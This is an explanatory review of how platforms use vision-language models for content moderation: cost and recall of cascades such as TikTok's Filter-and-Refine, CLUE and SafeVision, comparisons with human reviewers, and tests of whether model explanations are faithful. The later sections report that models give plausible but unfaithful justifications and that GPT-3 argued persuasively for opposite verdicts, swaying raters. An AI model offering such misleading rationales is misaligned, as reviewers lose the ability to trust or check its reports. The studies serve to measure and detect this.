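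## Cascades that examine only some content closely

A VLM needs more computing power than a simple classifier, and far more if it writes out its reasoning first, as the tests on Bluesky posts showed. Large video platforms receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day, and Wang and colleagues at TikTok considered it far too expensive to run a VLM on all of them. They instead built a cascade, a chain of stages in which those that need little computing power settle most cases and pass the rest to stages that need more.

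Extra computation helps more with some content than with other content. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, found that mid-sized models can handle most routine cases. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared two small VLMs that screen conversations with AI assistants. The one that answered without reasoning was better at recognising harmful answers and about 150 times faster, while the one that reasoned first was better at recognising harmful requests. A platform would want to use reasoning only where it improves the verdict.

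### Cost and recall

With two stages, the average cost of a post is:

cost = cost of stage 1 + share passed on × cost of stage 2

The share of violations that the whole cascade finds is:

overall recall = recall of stage 1 × recall of stage 2 on what it receives

In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 posts violate the policy. The first stage is a filter that costs 0.01 cents a post. The second is a VLM that costs 1 cent a post and recognises 90% of the violations it receives.

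| | Filter passes on 5% | Filter passes on 20% | VLM checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per post | 0.06 cents | 0.21 cents | 1 cent |
| Violations that reach the VLM | 160 | 190 | 200 |
| Violations found | 144 | 171 | 180 |
| Overall recall | 72% | 86% | 90% |

The strict filter cuts the cost by 94% but misses 40 of the 200 violations. Those 40 never reach the VLM, so even a perfect VLM would find only 160.

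The 90% is the weak point of such a calculation, because a platform can't simply use the VLM's recall on all posts. The VLM will do better than its average if the filter passes on mainly blatant violations, and worse if the filter settles those itself and passes on the doubtful ones. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) makes this point about cascades of language models in general.

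The same paper shows that a cascade can also be more accurate than either of its models. Suppose two models each answer half of all questions correctly, and a perfect checker passes a question to the second model only when the first is wrong. If the second model gets half of those right, the cascade is right 75% of the time. No real checker is perfect, but the example shows how much a cascade's accuracy depends on which questions are passed on.

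### TikTok's filter

The first stage of TikTok's Filter-and-Refine looks for videos that resemble known violations. It stores "seed videos", each a typical example of something harmful, and turns every new video into a list of numbers. If that list is close enough to a seed's, the video goes to the VLM.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the search system behind this filter in *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation*. They trained its model on 430 million videos, 230 million of which had detailed labels, so that videos with the same kind of risk would get similar lists of numbers. RA-HMD does much the same with memes. To choose seeds, TikTok looks for dense clusters of similar videos, takes suggestions from moderators, and checks how well each seed has worked. If 90 of the last 100 videos that a seed retrieved were violations, the seed is probably worth keeping.

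When a dangerous new challenge spreads, staff can add a few examples to the store of seeds and start catching copies within a day, whereas updating a classifier took five days on average.

### TikTok's VLM

The second stage is a version of LLaVA with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 300,000 items, a third of them moderation cases and the rest video captions and general questions about images. The model answers Yes or No, and the system uses the token score.

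The fine-tuned VLM beat the conventional classifier in the offline test (F1 of 0.61 against 0.37) with only 2% as many human-labelled examples. The wording of the prompt made little difference. Asking separately about the specific problem and the overall verdict worked best, but asking only for the verdict lowered F1 by 0.013.

The team then compared the cascade with TikTok's existing system on live traffic for 12 kinds of violation. Automatic actions rose by 41% on average, and by between 22% and 66% depending on the kind of violation. Precision improved by 19%, so the additional actions weren't just false alarms.

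The filter removed 97.5% of the traffic, and the researchers reported that the cascade used 1.5% of the computing needed to run the VLM on everything. These figures are not quite consistent, because if every video takes the VLM the same amount of computing, checking the remaining 2.5% should take at least 2.5% of that total, before counting the filter. The saving is large under either figure.

### Violations the filter misses

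TikTok's offline test used only videos that the filter had passed on, so the F1 of 0.61 measures how well the VLM sorts those videos and doesn't account for violations the filter discarded. The rise in correct actions in the live test doesn't show how many violations remain either. The researchers acknowledge that the filter may cause missed detections.

Liang and colleagues measured recall on three trends, where the search system found 96% to 100% of 486 videos and the conventional classifier found less than 3%. But TikTok had already identified these trends and chosen seeds for them, and a harmful video that resembles no seed could pass unnoticed.

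*UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader figure for a newer system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. In a simulation, the system's filter found 78% of violations, at a setting where 65% of the videos it selected were violations. Without the new VLM's contribution, it found 72%. Later stages could not raise the system's recall above 78% unless user reports or some other check caught violations the filter missed.

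UNIVID also shows how quickly the cost of using VLMs has changed. Its 7-billion-parameter VLM writes a caption of up to 150 words for every video on the platform for about $180 per million videos, while Gemini 2.5 Pro would cost about $3,400. The filter uses the captions and other signals to select videos, and a smaller VLM then decides which rule, if any, each selected video breaks. In simulations, the share of views that went to missed violations fell from 0.255% to 0.146%, and the company's measure of excessive enforcement fell from 35% to 22%.

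The captions give a human reviewer something to read about every video, including those the filter lets through. But on a test set of harmful videos, they included only 54% of the details that made the videos violations. On harmless videos, about 18% of the captions' content had no support in the reference description.

Filter-and-Refine's VLM produces one word, so a reviewer can see that a video scored 0.93 but not whether the problem was the picture, the speech or the caption.

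### How CLUE turns rules into questions

*MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade called CLUE, developed mainly at Meta. CLUE needs no fine-tuning and works through a policy in several steps. TikTok's filter selects suspicious-looking videos for closer examination, whereas CLUE selects questions that a VLM can't answer confidently. The VLM writes out its reasoning only for those questions.

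First, a language model rates how objective each rule is on a scale from 1 to 10 and rewrites any rule that scores below 9. One rule forbade showing people in swimwear or underwear with their legs spread "in a suggestive way" and scored 6. The new version forbade legs spread more than 90 degrees and scored 9. Accuracy on 100 generated images was 74% with the old rule and 98% with the new one.

The new rule is easier to apply, but it would also forbid images that few people would call suggestive, such as a photograph of a gymnast in swimwear doing the splits on a beach. A test that treats the rewritten rule as correct can't detect this problem. None of the 14 rewritten rules has an exception for news, medicine or education, and the VLMs in RuleSafe-VL had much of their trouble with exceptions.

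Next, CLUE discards rules that are irrelevant to the image. A small model called CLIP measures how similar the image is to each rule, and CLUE drops any rule with a similarity of 0.22 or less. This removed 67% of the rules while keeping 96.6% of those that an image violated. Like the first stage of any cascade, this filter limits what later stages examine, so if it discards a rule that the image breaks, the VLM never considers that rule.

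A language model has already split each rule into preconditions, which takes place once, before any images arrive. One rule forbids showing people or animals with "visible, bloody injuries that indicate imminent death". An image breaks it only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. A person or an animal is visible.
2. The body has visible, bloody injuries.
3. The injuries indicate imminent death.

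### Correcting the score for bias

For each condition, CLUE asks the VLM a yes-or-no question and computes a token score. These scores can be misleading, so the obvious threshold of 0.5 doesn't always work. When the researchers asked InternVL2, an open VLM, whether an image showed injuries indicating imminent death, many images that did show them scored below 0.5. The VLM had apparently learned from its training text that such injuries are unlikely, regardless of the image.

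CLUE therefore asks the same question again without the image. With a as the score with the image and b as the score without it, the quick decisions are:

not met if a − b < −0.3 × b

met if a − b > 0.8 × (1 − b)

These are the same as "not met if a is below 0.7 × b" and "met if a is above 0.8 + 0.2 × b". If b is 0.9, the VLM tends to score high even without the picture, so a score of 0.6 with the picture counts as a no. If b is 0.05, a score of 0.2 with the picture is four times the score without it, so CLUE examines the case more closely instead of counting it as a no.

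A second correction deals with misleading backgrounds. In one image, a VLM concluded that an animal's throat had been slit because there was blood on the ground and on its legs. CLUE finds the central object with a separate detector, removes that region and asks the question again. If d is the score for the altered image, the condition is met when:

a − d > 0.6

A large drop means that the object, not its surroundings, produced the high score. CLUE uses this test only if the detector locates the object with enough confidence.

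### One photograph through the thresholds

Suppose the photograph of a leg with a deep open wound has a similarity of 0.27 to the rule about deadly injuries, so the rule remains under consideration. With invented scores, the results for the three conditions are as follows.

| Condition | Score without image | Not met below | Met above | Score with image | Quick decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
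| A person or an animal is visible | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.97 | Met |
| Visible, bloody injuries | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.80 | None |
| Injuries indicate imminent death | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.35 | None |

CLUE settles the first condition immediately. To check the second, it removes the leg from the picture, and the score drops from 0.80 to 0.12. This drop of 0.68 exceeds the 0.6 threshold, so the condition is met.

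That test can't settle the third condition, because a score of 0.35 can't drop by more than 0.35. The VLM therefore has to reason in writing, then summarise its answer and reasons in a short record. Suppose it writes that the wound is deep but confined to the leg, and that nothing suggests the person is dying. The third condition isn't met, so the photograph doesn't break this rule. CLUE would then check the other relevant rules.

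CLUE would have produced no written reasoning if the third condition had scored 0.10 or 0.90. At 0.10, it would have reached the same verdict, and at 0.90, it would have classified the photograph as unsafe and named the rule.

The order of the steps also matters, because CLUE checks whether a score is high enough for quick acceptance before it tests the background. The background test can therefore add quick acceptances but can't overturn one. If blood on the ground raised the third score to 0.90, for example, CLUE would accept the condition without removing the leg from the image to check.

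### CLUE's results

The researchers tested CLUE on AI-generated images, about 700 of them unsafe and 700 safe but close to breaking a rule. The table compares CLUE's accuracy with the VLM's accuracy when given all the rules in one prompt.

| Model | All rules, direct answer | All rules, reasoning first | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 68.0% | 62.2% | 86.3% |
| InternVL2 (8B) | 65.9% | 65.0% | 87.4% |
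| LLaVA-1.6 (34B) | 66.6% | 62.5% | 86.2% |
| InternVL2 (76B) | 85.5% | 82.2% | 94.8% |

Simply telling the models to reason first made all four less accurate. Fine-tuned models also became less accurate on hateful memes when they explained first. CLUE was far more accurate than either kind of prompt.

For the two smallest models, the gain brought many more false alarms. When given all the rules in one prompt and asked for a direct answer, they found about a third of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe ones. With CLUE, they found about 90% and wrongly flagged about 16%, judging by the published recall and accuracy. On 10,000 posts with 200 violations, those rates would produce about 180 correct flags and nearly 1,600 false ones. The number of false flags would probably be lower in practice, because ordinary posts are easier to judge than images designed to be borderline.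 The largest model wrongly flagged only about 6% of safe images.

CLUE didn't help with every rule. The largest model made no mistakes on the rule about deadly injuries when it had all the rules in one prompt, but with CLUE it missed 7.5% of the violations. On kissing with exposed teeth, however, CLUE raised its recall from 9% to 93%. A platform could use the simple prompt for the rules on which that prompt already works.

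The researchers removed parts one at a time and found that the corrected token scores mattered most. Accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 fell from 87.4% to 66.6% without them, and to 82.7% without the split into preconditions. Removing the background test lowered recall only from 91.2% to 90.5%, but raised the average number of times the VLM had to reason per image from 1.16 to 1.32.

CLUE is slow, even though it limits written reasoning to about one question per image. It took 22 seconds per image with the smaller InternVL2 model on one A100 chip, and 102 seconds with the larger one on four. CLUE asks about each condition of each remaining rule separately, sometimes two or three times. Wang, Hu and colleagues say it is slower than a single prompt with all the rules, and suggest using its verdicts to train a smaller model. At these speeds, it would suit the last stage of a platform's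 cascade better than the first.

*SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of the same idea for videos. A small classifier reads the VLM's internal state and gives a probability for each category in the policy. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, its category is the verdict. Otherwise the VLM reasons in writing, using captions of individual frames and the classifier's probabilities.

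### Two speeds in one model

SafeVision, an image-screening model with 8 billion parameters, lets an operator choose between speed and explanations through the prompt. The fast mode gives only a category, such as "sexual", while the other mode also gives a reason of fewer than 30 words. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the average time per image on one H100 chip.

| System | Output | Time per image | Average accuracy on six datasets |
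|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVision, fast mode | Category | 0.065 s | 89.1% |
| SafeVision, explaining mode | Category and reason | 0.313 s | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o | Category and reason | 5.011 s | 83.5% |

Explaining its verdicts takes SafeVision almost five times as long but doesn't reduce its accuracy on average, probably because it writes the verdict first, so a poor explanation can't lead it to the wrong one. It gives no reason when it considers an image safe. For categories that weren't in its training, however, the researchers prompt it to give a description and a reason before the verdict.

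SafeVision's developers made it faster by turning each category name into a single token, which cut the response time by 18%, and by limiting the length of the output. The comparison with GPT-4o is weak evidence of how efficient SafeVision's design is, because GPT-4o is a much larger model that runs on OpenAI's servers.

SafeVision's training also addresses the problem that a long explanation can crowd out the verdict. It gives tokens that state the verdict more weight in the loss:

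loss = Σ (weight × token loss) / Σ weight

With a 30-token explanation and a one-token verdict, giving the verdict a weight of 10 raises its share of the total from 3% to 25%. Accuracy improved as the researchers increased the weight up to a point, then declined.

SafeVision's lead over GPT-4o depends heavily on the test. On the developers' own two datasets, SafeVision was right 92% and 91% of the time, compared with 83% and 76% for GPT-4o. On UnsafeBench, which another team built, SafeVision scored 71% and GPT-4o 70%, and SafeVision wrongly flagged 16% of the safe images, compared with 7% for GPT-4o. SafeVision's explanations scored 9.0 out of 10 and GPT-4o's scored 8.0, but GPT-4o did the scoring, and no people rated the explanations.

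The fast mode is also somewhat less flexible. In the published templates, the explaining mode receives the policy's categories and their definitions, while the fast mode receives only the question of which category the image belongs to, so it has to rely on the definitions it learned in training.

### VLMs and human reviewers

The last stage of many cascades is a person. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared six VLMs with professional reviewers at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing next to unsuitable videos. They collected 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. They used a third to test for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, a third for death, injury and war, and a third for children's content, which is harmless but which some advertisers, such as alcohol brands, have to avoid. The table shows the results and the cost of judging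 all 1,500 videos.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

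Human review costs about 65 cents a video, and Gemini Flash-Lite about 2 cents. The reviewers' F1 of 0.98 is probably too high, because it means that a senior colleague who checked a sample of their work seldom corrected them. The models had to match labels that those same reviewers had produced. Scoring both against a separate panel would be fairer. All six models are also old by now.

Levi and colleagues suggest using a VLM as a first filter and having people check what it flags. Gemini 2.0 Flash is the natural choice because it missed only 2% of the unsuitable videos. At the rates in the table, it would flag about 960 of the 1,500 videos. If each of these took people as long to check as any other video, the total cost would be about $680, a saving of only 30%.

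The saving is small because more than half of the videos in this set were unsuitable. If only 2% were unsuitable, Gemini would flag about 24% of all the videos, nearly all by mistake, and the cost would fall to about $290. Overall recall would be roughly 0.98 × 0.97, or 95%, if people recognise the violations Gemini flags as reliably as they recognise violations on average.

Most of the models' cost comes from processing video, which accounted for about $53 of the $56 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With text alone, that model's F1 fell only to 0.86. A text-only first stage would therefore be very cheap, but risky for content about death, injury and war, where F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.79.

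Adding a second VLM doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes as the first. All six models labelled a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, apparently because of the word "addiction". Two of them did the same with a "grass dealer" who ran a lawn-care company. If a cascade sends a video to a second model only when the first model's confidence is low, videos mislabelled like this may never reach a model that would label them correctly.

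### Confident mistakes come without an explanation

CLUE and SafeLens produce written reasoning only when a quick score is inconclusive. This saves money, but it leaves mistakes unexplained when the quick score is confident and wrong. Suppose a system settles 9,500 of 10,000 posts quickly and gets 98% of them right, then reasons about the other 500 and gets 80% right. It makes 190 mistakes on the quick cases and 100 on the others, so nearly two thirds of its mistakes have no explanation, even though the quick verdicts are much more accurate.

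Better confidence scores would reduce the problem. *UCCI* (2026), a study of text-only cascades, found that a threshold chosen for one kind of work often fails on another, and that most of the benefit comes from turning scores into realistic probabilities of error. When used to find names and similar items in text, its method cost 31% less than using the large model for everything, while keeping an F1 of 0.91. Moderation may be harder, given how overconfident the language models in Hu's tests were.

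A platform could instead choose which verdicts to explain based on their consequences. If SafeVision screened every image in its fast mode and then explained only the 5% it flagged, the average time per image would be 0.065 + 0.05 × 0.313, or about 0.08 seconds, which is about a quarter of the time the explaining mode takes. The researchers didn't test this arrangement, and the two modes might sometimes disagree about an image.

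Missed violations would still have no explanation, because nothing would have flagged them. To find them, a platform has to ask people to review a random sample of the posts that its cascade let through, including posts that the first filter excluded from closer review.

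## Whether explanations give the real reasons and help reviewers

A cascade explains only some of its verdicts, and even those explanations may not give the real reasons. Suppose a VLM flags a photograph of a leg with a deep open wound and writes that the picture shows exposed tissue. A reviewer sees the tissue and agrees. But the model may have flagged the photograph because so much of it is red. In that case it might also flag a photograph of a bowl of tomato soup, and the reviewer could not have predicted that from the explanation.

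### Plausible, coherent and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it believable, coherent if the verdict follows from it, and faithful if it states what caused the verdict. In the table's example, the model flagged the photograph because of the red in it.

| Explanation of the verdict "unsafe" | Plausible | Coherent | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph shows exposed tissue, which the policy forbids | Yes | Yes | No |
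| The photograph comes from a nursing lesson, which the policy allows | Yes | No | No |
| Much of the photograph is red | No | No | Yes |

A reviewer would dismiss the last explanation, though it is the only one that would help a developer fix the model.

People who rate explanations can judge whether they are plausible and coherent, but not whether they are faithful, because raters can't see what caused the verdict. This limit applies to the raters who found ExPO-HM's explanations coherent.

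A model's explanations can also become incoherent when someone asks follow-up questions. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested four text-only models on five datasets. Each model judged whether a text was toxic and listed its reasons. If it had answered "toxic", the researchers gave it one of those reasons at a time and asked whether that reason was enough. If it had answered "not toxic", they left out one reason and asked whether it needed any reasons beyond those that remained. The reasons looked plausible at first, but the models' follow-up answers were often inconsistent with them.

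This test may be too strict because it assumes that any single reason for calling a text toxic should be enough. "The text names a religious group" justifies the verdict only together with what the text says about the group, so a model that labels this reason insufficient is correct.

Faithfulness needs a different kind of test, in which researchers change the input and watch the verdict. *X-MuTeST*, a multilingual benchmark for explaining hate speech in text, measures how much a model's confidence drops when the important words are hidden:

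comprehensiveness = confidence with the full text − confidence without the cited words

If hiding the highest-ranked words lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.35, the model depended on them. If confidence falls only to 0.88, something else in the text was enough for the verdict. *X-MuTeST* (2026) hides the top five words or word pieces. A picture has no words to delete, so researchers have to alter the picture itself.

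### Explaining after or before the verdict

If a platform asks for an explanation after the verdict, the verdict becomes part of the input for the explanation:

P(verdict, explanation | post) = P(verdict | post) × P(explanation | verdict, post)

An explanation that a model writes after choosing a label can't have influenced that choice. It may still be faithful if the model picks out the features that led to the label. But the model can also write something that merely fits the label, as people do when they justify a decision they made on instinct.

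A language model can easily justify opposite verdicts on the same post. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, a text-only model, explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and also why it was not. One tweet suggested banning Nazis before worrying about the tweeter's own posts. GPT-3 argued that the tweet was hateful because it downplayed Nazi ideology, and also that it was harmless because it attacked nobody.

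Readers rated how persuasive the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 5. For tweets that the dataset labelled harmless, short explanations of why they were hateful scored 3.37, while those of why they were harmless scored 3.03. The less accurate explanations were more persuasive, so a reviewer can't rely on an explanation's persuasiveness to tell whether the verdict is correct.

Chance and Chang found that definitions changed text-only models' justifications more than their verdicts, which also suggests that a model's justification can change without its verdict changing. Their prompt asked for the label first and the reason last.

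When the model writes its explanation first, the explanation can affect the verdict. But the model may still base the verdict directly on the post. If it answers "unsafe" 95% of the time after writing that the photograph shows exposed tissue, and 94% of the time after writing that it shows a harmless leg, the explanation makes almost no difference. Even an explanation that strongly affects the verdict can leave out the original cause. For example, the model may have written about exposed tissue because of the red in the photograph, without mentioning the color.

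### Editing out the cited feature

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, describe a way to test explanations of pictures. The method, called EDCT, works as follows:

1. A VLM answers a question about a picture and then explains its answer.
2. A language model finds the visual feature that the explanation treats as decisive and writes an instruction for changing it.
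3. An image editor makes that change and leaves the rest of the picture alone.
4. The VLM answers the same question about the edited picture and explains its new answer.
5. A language model judges whether the new answer and the new explanation fit the change.

In one example, the VLM labels a man a doctor and gives the stethoscope around his neck as the reason. The editor replaces the stethoscope with red headphones. If the VLM still answers "doctor" and mentions a stethoscope, its explanation fails.

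The judge gives the new answer a 1 if it fits the change and a 0 if it doesn't, and does the same for the new explanation. The final score is the product of the two, so it is 1 only if both fit. The researchers tested five VLMs on 120 pictures with questions. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

| Model | New answer fits | New explanation fits | Both fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 60% | 50% | 44% |
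| Pixtral (12B) | 61% | 62% | 50% |
| InternVL3 (14B) | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 66% | 63% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 74% | 67% |

Even the best model failed a third of the time. However, these were general questions that required some outside knowledge, and none involved moderation.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead is also doubtful, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same developer, was used to choose the features and judge the results. When the researchers used a Qwen model for both tasks instead, Flash's score fell from 67% to 56%, level with the second-best models in the table. Changing the image editor made much less difference.

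A failed test doesn't always mean that an explanation was unfaithful. The man in the example also wears a white coat, so a model could reasonably still call him a doctor after the stethoscope is removed, even if it had relied on both. The judge works from the editing instruction and the VLM's written responses, so the VLM may fail the test because the editor didn't make the change. Passing the test shows that the cited feature matters, but features the explanation left out may matter too.

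A moderation version of EDCT could start with the Hateful Memes dataset, which already contains edited pairs. If a model explains that the skunk meme is hateful because it compares the reader to a skunk, its verdict should change when roses replace the skunk. For the photograph of the leg, an editor could cover the wound with a clean bandage. CLUE's background test similarly removes the central object from an image, but to reach a verdict rather than to check an explanation. Developers might need to run their own image editor, since commercial ones may block graphic or sexual pictures.

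### When models reason first about persuasive images

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, tested explanations that models write before their verdicts. Four small open VLMs had to decide whether a picture would persuade people to follow a message, and they often took a shortcut. Given the message "Make coffee at home", one called a picture of a kitchen persuasive because it contained a coffee machine, although people had rated the picture unpersuasive. A moderation model that treats any visible wound as a violation would make the same kind of mistake.

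The researchers checked three things about each explanation. Groundedness is whether the picture supports what the explanation claims. Consistency is whether the verdict follows from the explanation, which is the same as coherence. Sensitivity is whether the verdict depends on the evidence that the explanation cites. To measure sensitivity, GPT-5 wrote an instruction for weakening that evidence, an image editor carried it out, and the researchers compared the model's confidence before and after:

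change = log P(verdict | original picture) − log P(verdict | edited picture)

An explanation passes if editing the cited evidence lowers confidence at all, so a fall from 90% to 89% counts as much as a fall from 90% to 40%. This makes the test more lenient than EDCT. An edit could cause a tiny drop by accident, but the researchers also tried random edits and concluded that the cited evidence did matter.

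They then fine-tuned the models on explanations written by larger models. Average groundedness rose from 61.5% to 79.3%, and consistency rose by about nine percentage points. Verdicts also became much more accurate. For example, fine-tuning raised the small Gemma model's score from 55% to 76% when it explained before giving its verdict, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

However, sensitivity was highest before the fine-tuning, and it dropped sharply for LLaVA. The training made explanations more accurate about the picture and more coherent with the verdict, but the verdicts depended less on the evidence cited, which checking only accuracy and coherence would not have revealed.

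Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger models' explanations listed many visual details, some of which hardly mattered, and that the small models learned to do the same. Another possible cause is that the larger models had the correct label when they wrote their explanations. Training on these explanations teaches the small models to write reasons that fit a verdict, but not necessarily to use those reasons to reach it. Kmainasi and colleagues trained their meme model on reasoning produced in the same way, so it may have the same weakness.

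The measurements are rough. Each test set had only about 206 examples, though the researchers repeated the experiment with five splits of the data. Annotators judged that about a quarter of the edits hadn't changed the picture's persuasiveness as intended, and the outputs of the model used to assess groundedness agreed only moderately with people's judgments (kappa 0.42). The researchers say that their tests can't prove that a model relied on its stated reasons.

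### Checking an explanation against the picture

A reviewer may still benefit from knowing whether an explanation describes the picture correctly, even if nobody knows whether it is faithful. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two scores for this. One, visual fidelity, measures whether the picture contains the details that the explanation mentions. A language model turns those details into yes-or-no questions, a VLM answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

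Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives:

contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all possible answers

In their example, a VLM labels a photograph of a building with a clock as taken at "noon", when the right answer is "afternoon". Its explanation mentions the clock but not the time it shows, and adds that the shadows suggest the sun is at its highest. Only half of the details are correct, so the fidelity score is 0.50. A separate model gives a probability of 0.98 that the explanation supports "noon", 0.72 that it supports "afternoon" and 0.01 that it supports "morning". The contrastiveness score is 0.98 divided by the sum of the three, 1.71, which gives 0.57. The explanation sounds convincing, but it fits "afternoon" almost as well as "noon".

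The researchers asked people who couldn't see the pictures to judge whether a VLM's answers were right. Showing participants the product of the two scores alongside the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points.

These scores could help a moderation team whose reviewers read the explanation before deciding whether to open a graphic image. Contrastiveness would be useful when labels are similar, since an explanation that mentions only bare skin supports "nudity" about as well as "sexual". But the scores worked better on some tests than on others. On multiple-choice questions about pictures, right answers got a combined score 0.30 higher on average than wrong ones. On photographs taken by blind people, the gap was only 0.06, and GPT-4o's wrong answers scored slightly higher than its right ones.

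Neither score measures faithfulness in the sense used here. The VLMs in this study mostly gave their answers before their explanations, and an explanation can describe a picture accurately without giving the reason for the answer.

### Which rules the models cited

Majumdar and colleagues asked VLMs to quote the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their verdicts on posts from the moderated set. They sent this request as a second message, after the model had chosen a label. They told the model to give only the justification for its conclusion and added, "Do not describe your reasoning process or alternatives you considered." The quotations were therefore meant to justify the verdicts, not to show how the models reached them.

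Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules, and Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. About 40% were cited by neither model. The models didn't necessarily overlook these rules. Half of the 177 come from the Community Guidelines, which also cover topics such as spam, copyright and hacking, while the researchers chose posts with labels such as nudity and rudeness. A rule can also affect a verdict without appearing in the justification. For example, a model might consider an exception, find that it doesn't apply and not mention it.

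The researchers then compared how often Gemma and Qwen cited each rule. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two models spread their citations over the rules in exactly the same way and rises as the patterns move apart:

divergence = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

Here p and q are the shares of each model's citations that go to a given rule, and m is the average of p and q. With only two rules and logarithms to base 2, the divergence would be about 0.08 if the first rule made up two thirds of one model's citations and one third of the other's. It would be about 0.35 if those shares were five sixths and one sixth.

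| Pair of models | Divergence, same verdict | Divergence, different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The models cited much the same rules when they chose the same label, but their citations differed when their labels did. Majumdar and colleagues take this as evidence that the models interpret the same policy differently.

That may be true, but the pattern would look much the same if the citations had nothing to do with why the models chose their labels. Two models that both answer "rude" will probably both quote the definition of rudeness, whatever made them choose that label, while two that answer "pornography" and "sexual" will probably quote different definitions. Part of the difference may also be chance, because Gemma and Qwen disagreed on only about 200 posts, and patterns based on fewer citations tend to differ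 more.

A better test would be to remove the cited rule from the prompt and ask for a new verdict. For example, Qwen might call a post safe and quote the exception for swearing at objects. If that exception influenced the verdict, removing it should make Qwen more likely to call the post rude. The researchers removed whole layers of the policy, which changed some verdicts, but they didn't remove individual rules. Another test would be to change Gemma's answer in the conversation from "rude" to "safe" and ask it to explain. A fluent defence of "safe" would show that such citations reveal little about what caused the verdict.

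The citations are still useful because a reviewer can check whether the policy contains the quoted rule and whether that rule covers the post. The second check is especially important because models in RuleSafe-VL often recognised content but misapplied exceptions.

People also disagree about what counts as a good justification. The two researchers who compared Gemma's and Qwen's conflicting decisions also chose which model had supported its own decision better. They agreed about as poorly on the support (kappa 0.25) as on the decisions (0.27). They preferred Gemma's support in 51% of all cases where the models disagreed, and in 79% of those where Gemma had answered "sexual" and Qwen "pornography".

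The annotators could prefer the justification for a verdict they thought was wrong. When one model labeled a post rude and the other labeled it safe, the annotators agreed on which model justified its verdict better in 60% of cases, more often than they agreed on which verdict was better. These ratings measure how convincing the justifications are, so they can't show which model gave its real reasons.

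### Explanations and the speed of moderators

An explanation can save a reviewer time even if it doesn't give the model's real reasons. If it points to the offending part of a post, the reviewer can check that part directly. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainability and Hate Speech* with 25 professional moderators from Snapchat and text-only posts. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, a third without any explanation, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with the important words highlighted and tagged. For "immigrants are parasites", the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

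Moderators took about 18 seconds per post without help. The tags saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while the policy rule made no difference. Over 10,000 posts, the tags would save nearly four hours. Most moderators ignored the policy rule or looked at it only when in doubt, probably because they already knew the policy. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tags.

The effect varied widely between moderators. With the tags, nine became significantly faster, three became slower and the rest didn't change. All three who slowed down had seen the tags in the first part of the experiment, when the posts were still unfamiliar.

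People had written the original explanations, and the researchers had corrected many of them. They didn't use a model's explanations because the best model available was wrong about half the time. To imitate a fallible system, they gave 10% of the posts a wrong explanation and included another 10% that broke no rule. The moderators were no less accurate than before, even on those posts. Current VLMs could probably produce better explanations than the models of that time, but a platform would need to measure their error rate before expecting the same benefit.

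### When explanations mislead

People without a moderator's training seem easier to mislead. Wang, Hee and colleagues recruited 2,400 people online to rate from 1 to 5 how hateful the 100 tweets were, with and without GPT-3's explanations. The table shows average ratings for the short explanations.

| Explanation shown | Harmless tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
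| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

Ratings shifted when raters saw an argument for one side but barely changed when they saw arguments for both. The researchers also report that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets, but that figure is less reliable. They counted a tweet as misclassified if its majority label differed from the one given by an earlier group who had seen no explanation. Three new raters would sometimes reach a different majority even without explanations, especially since the original annotators had disagreed on half the tweets.

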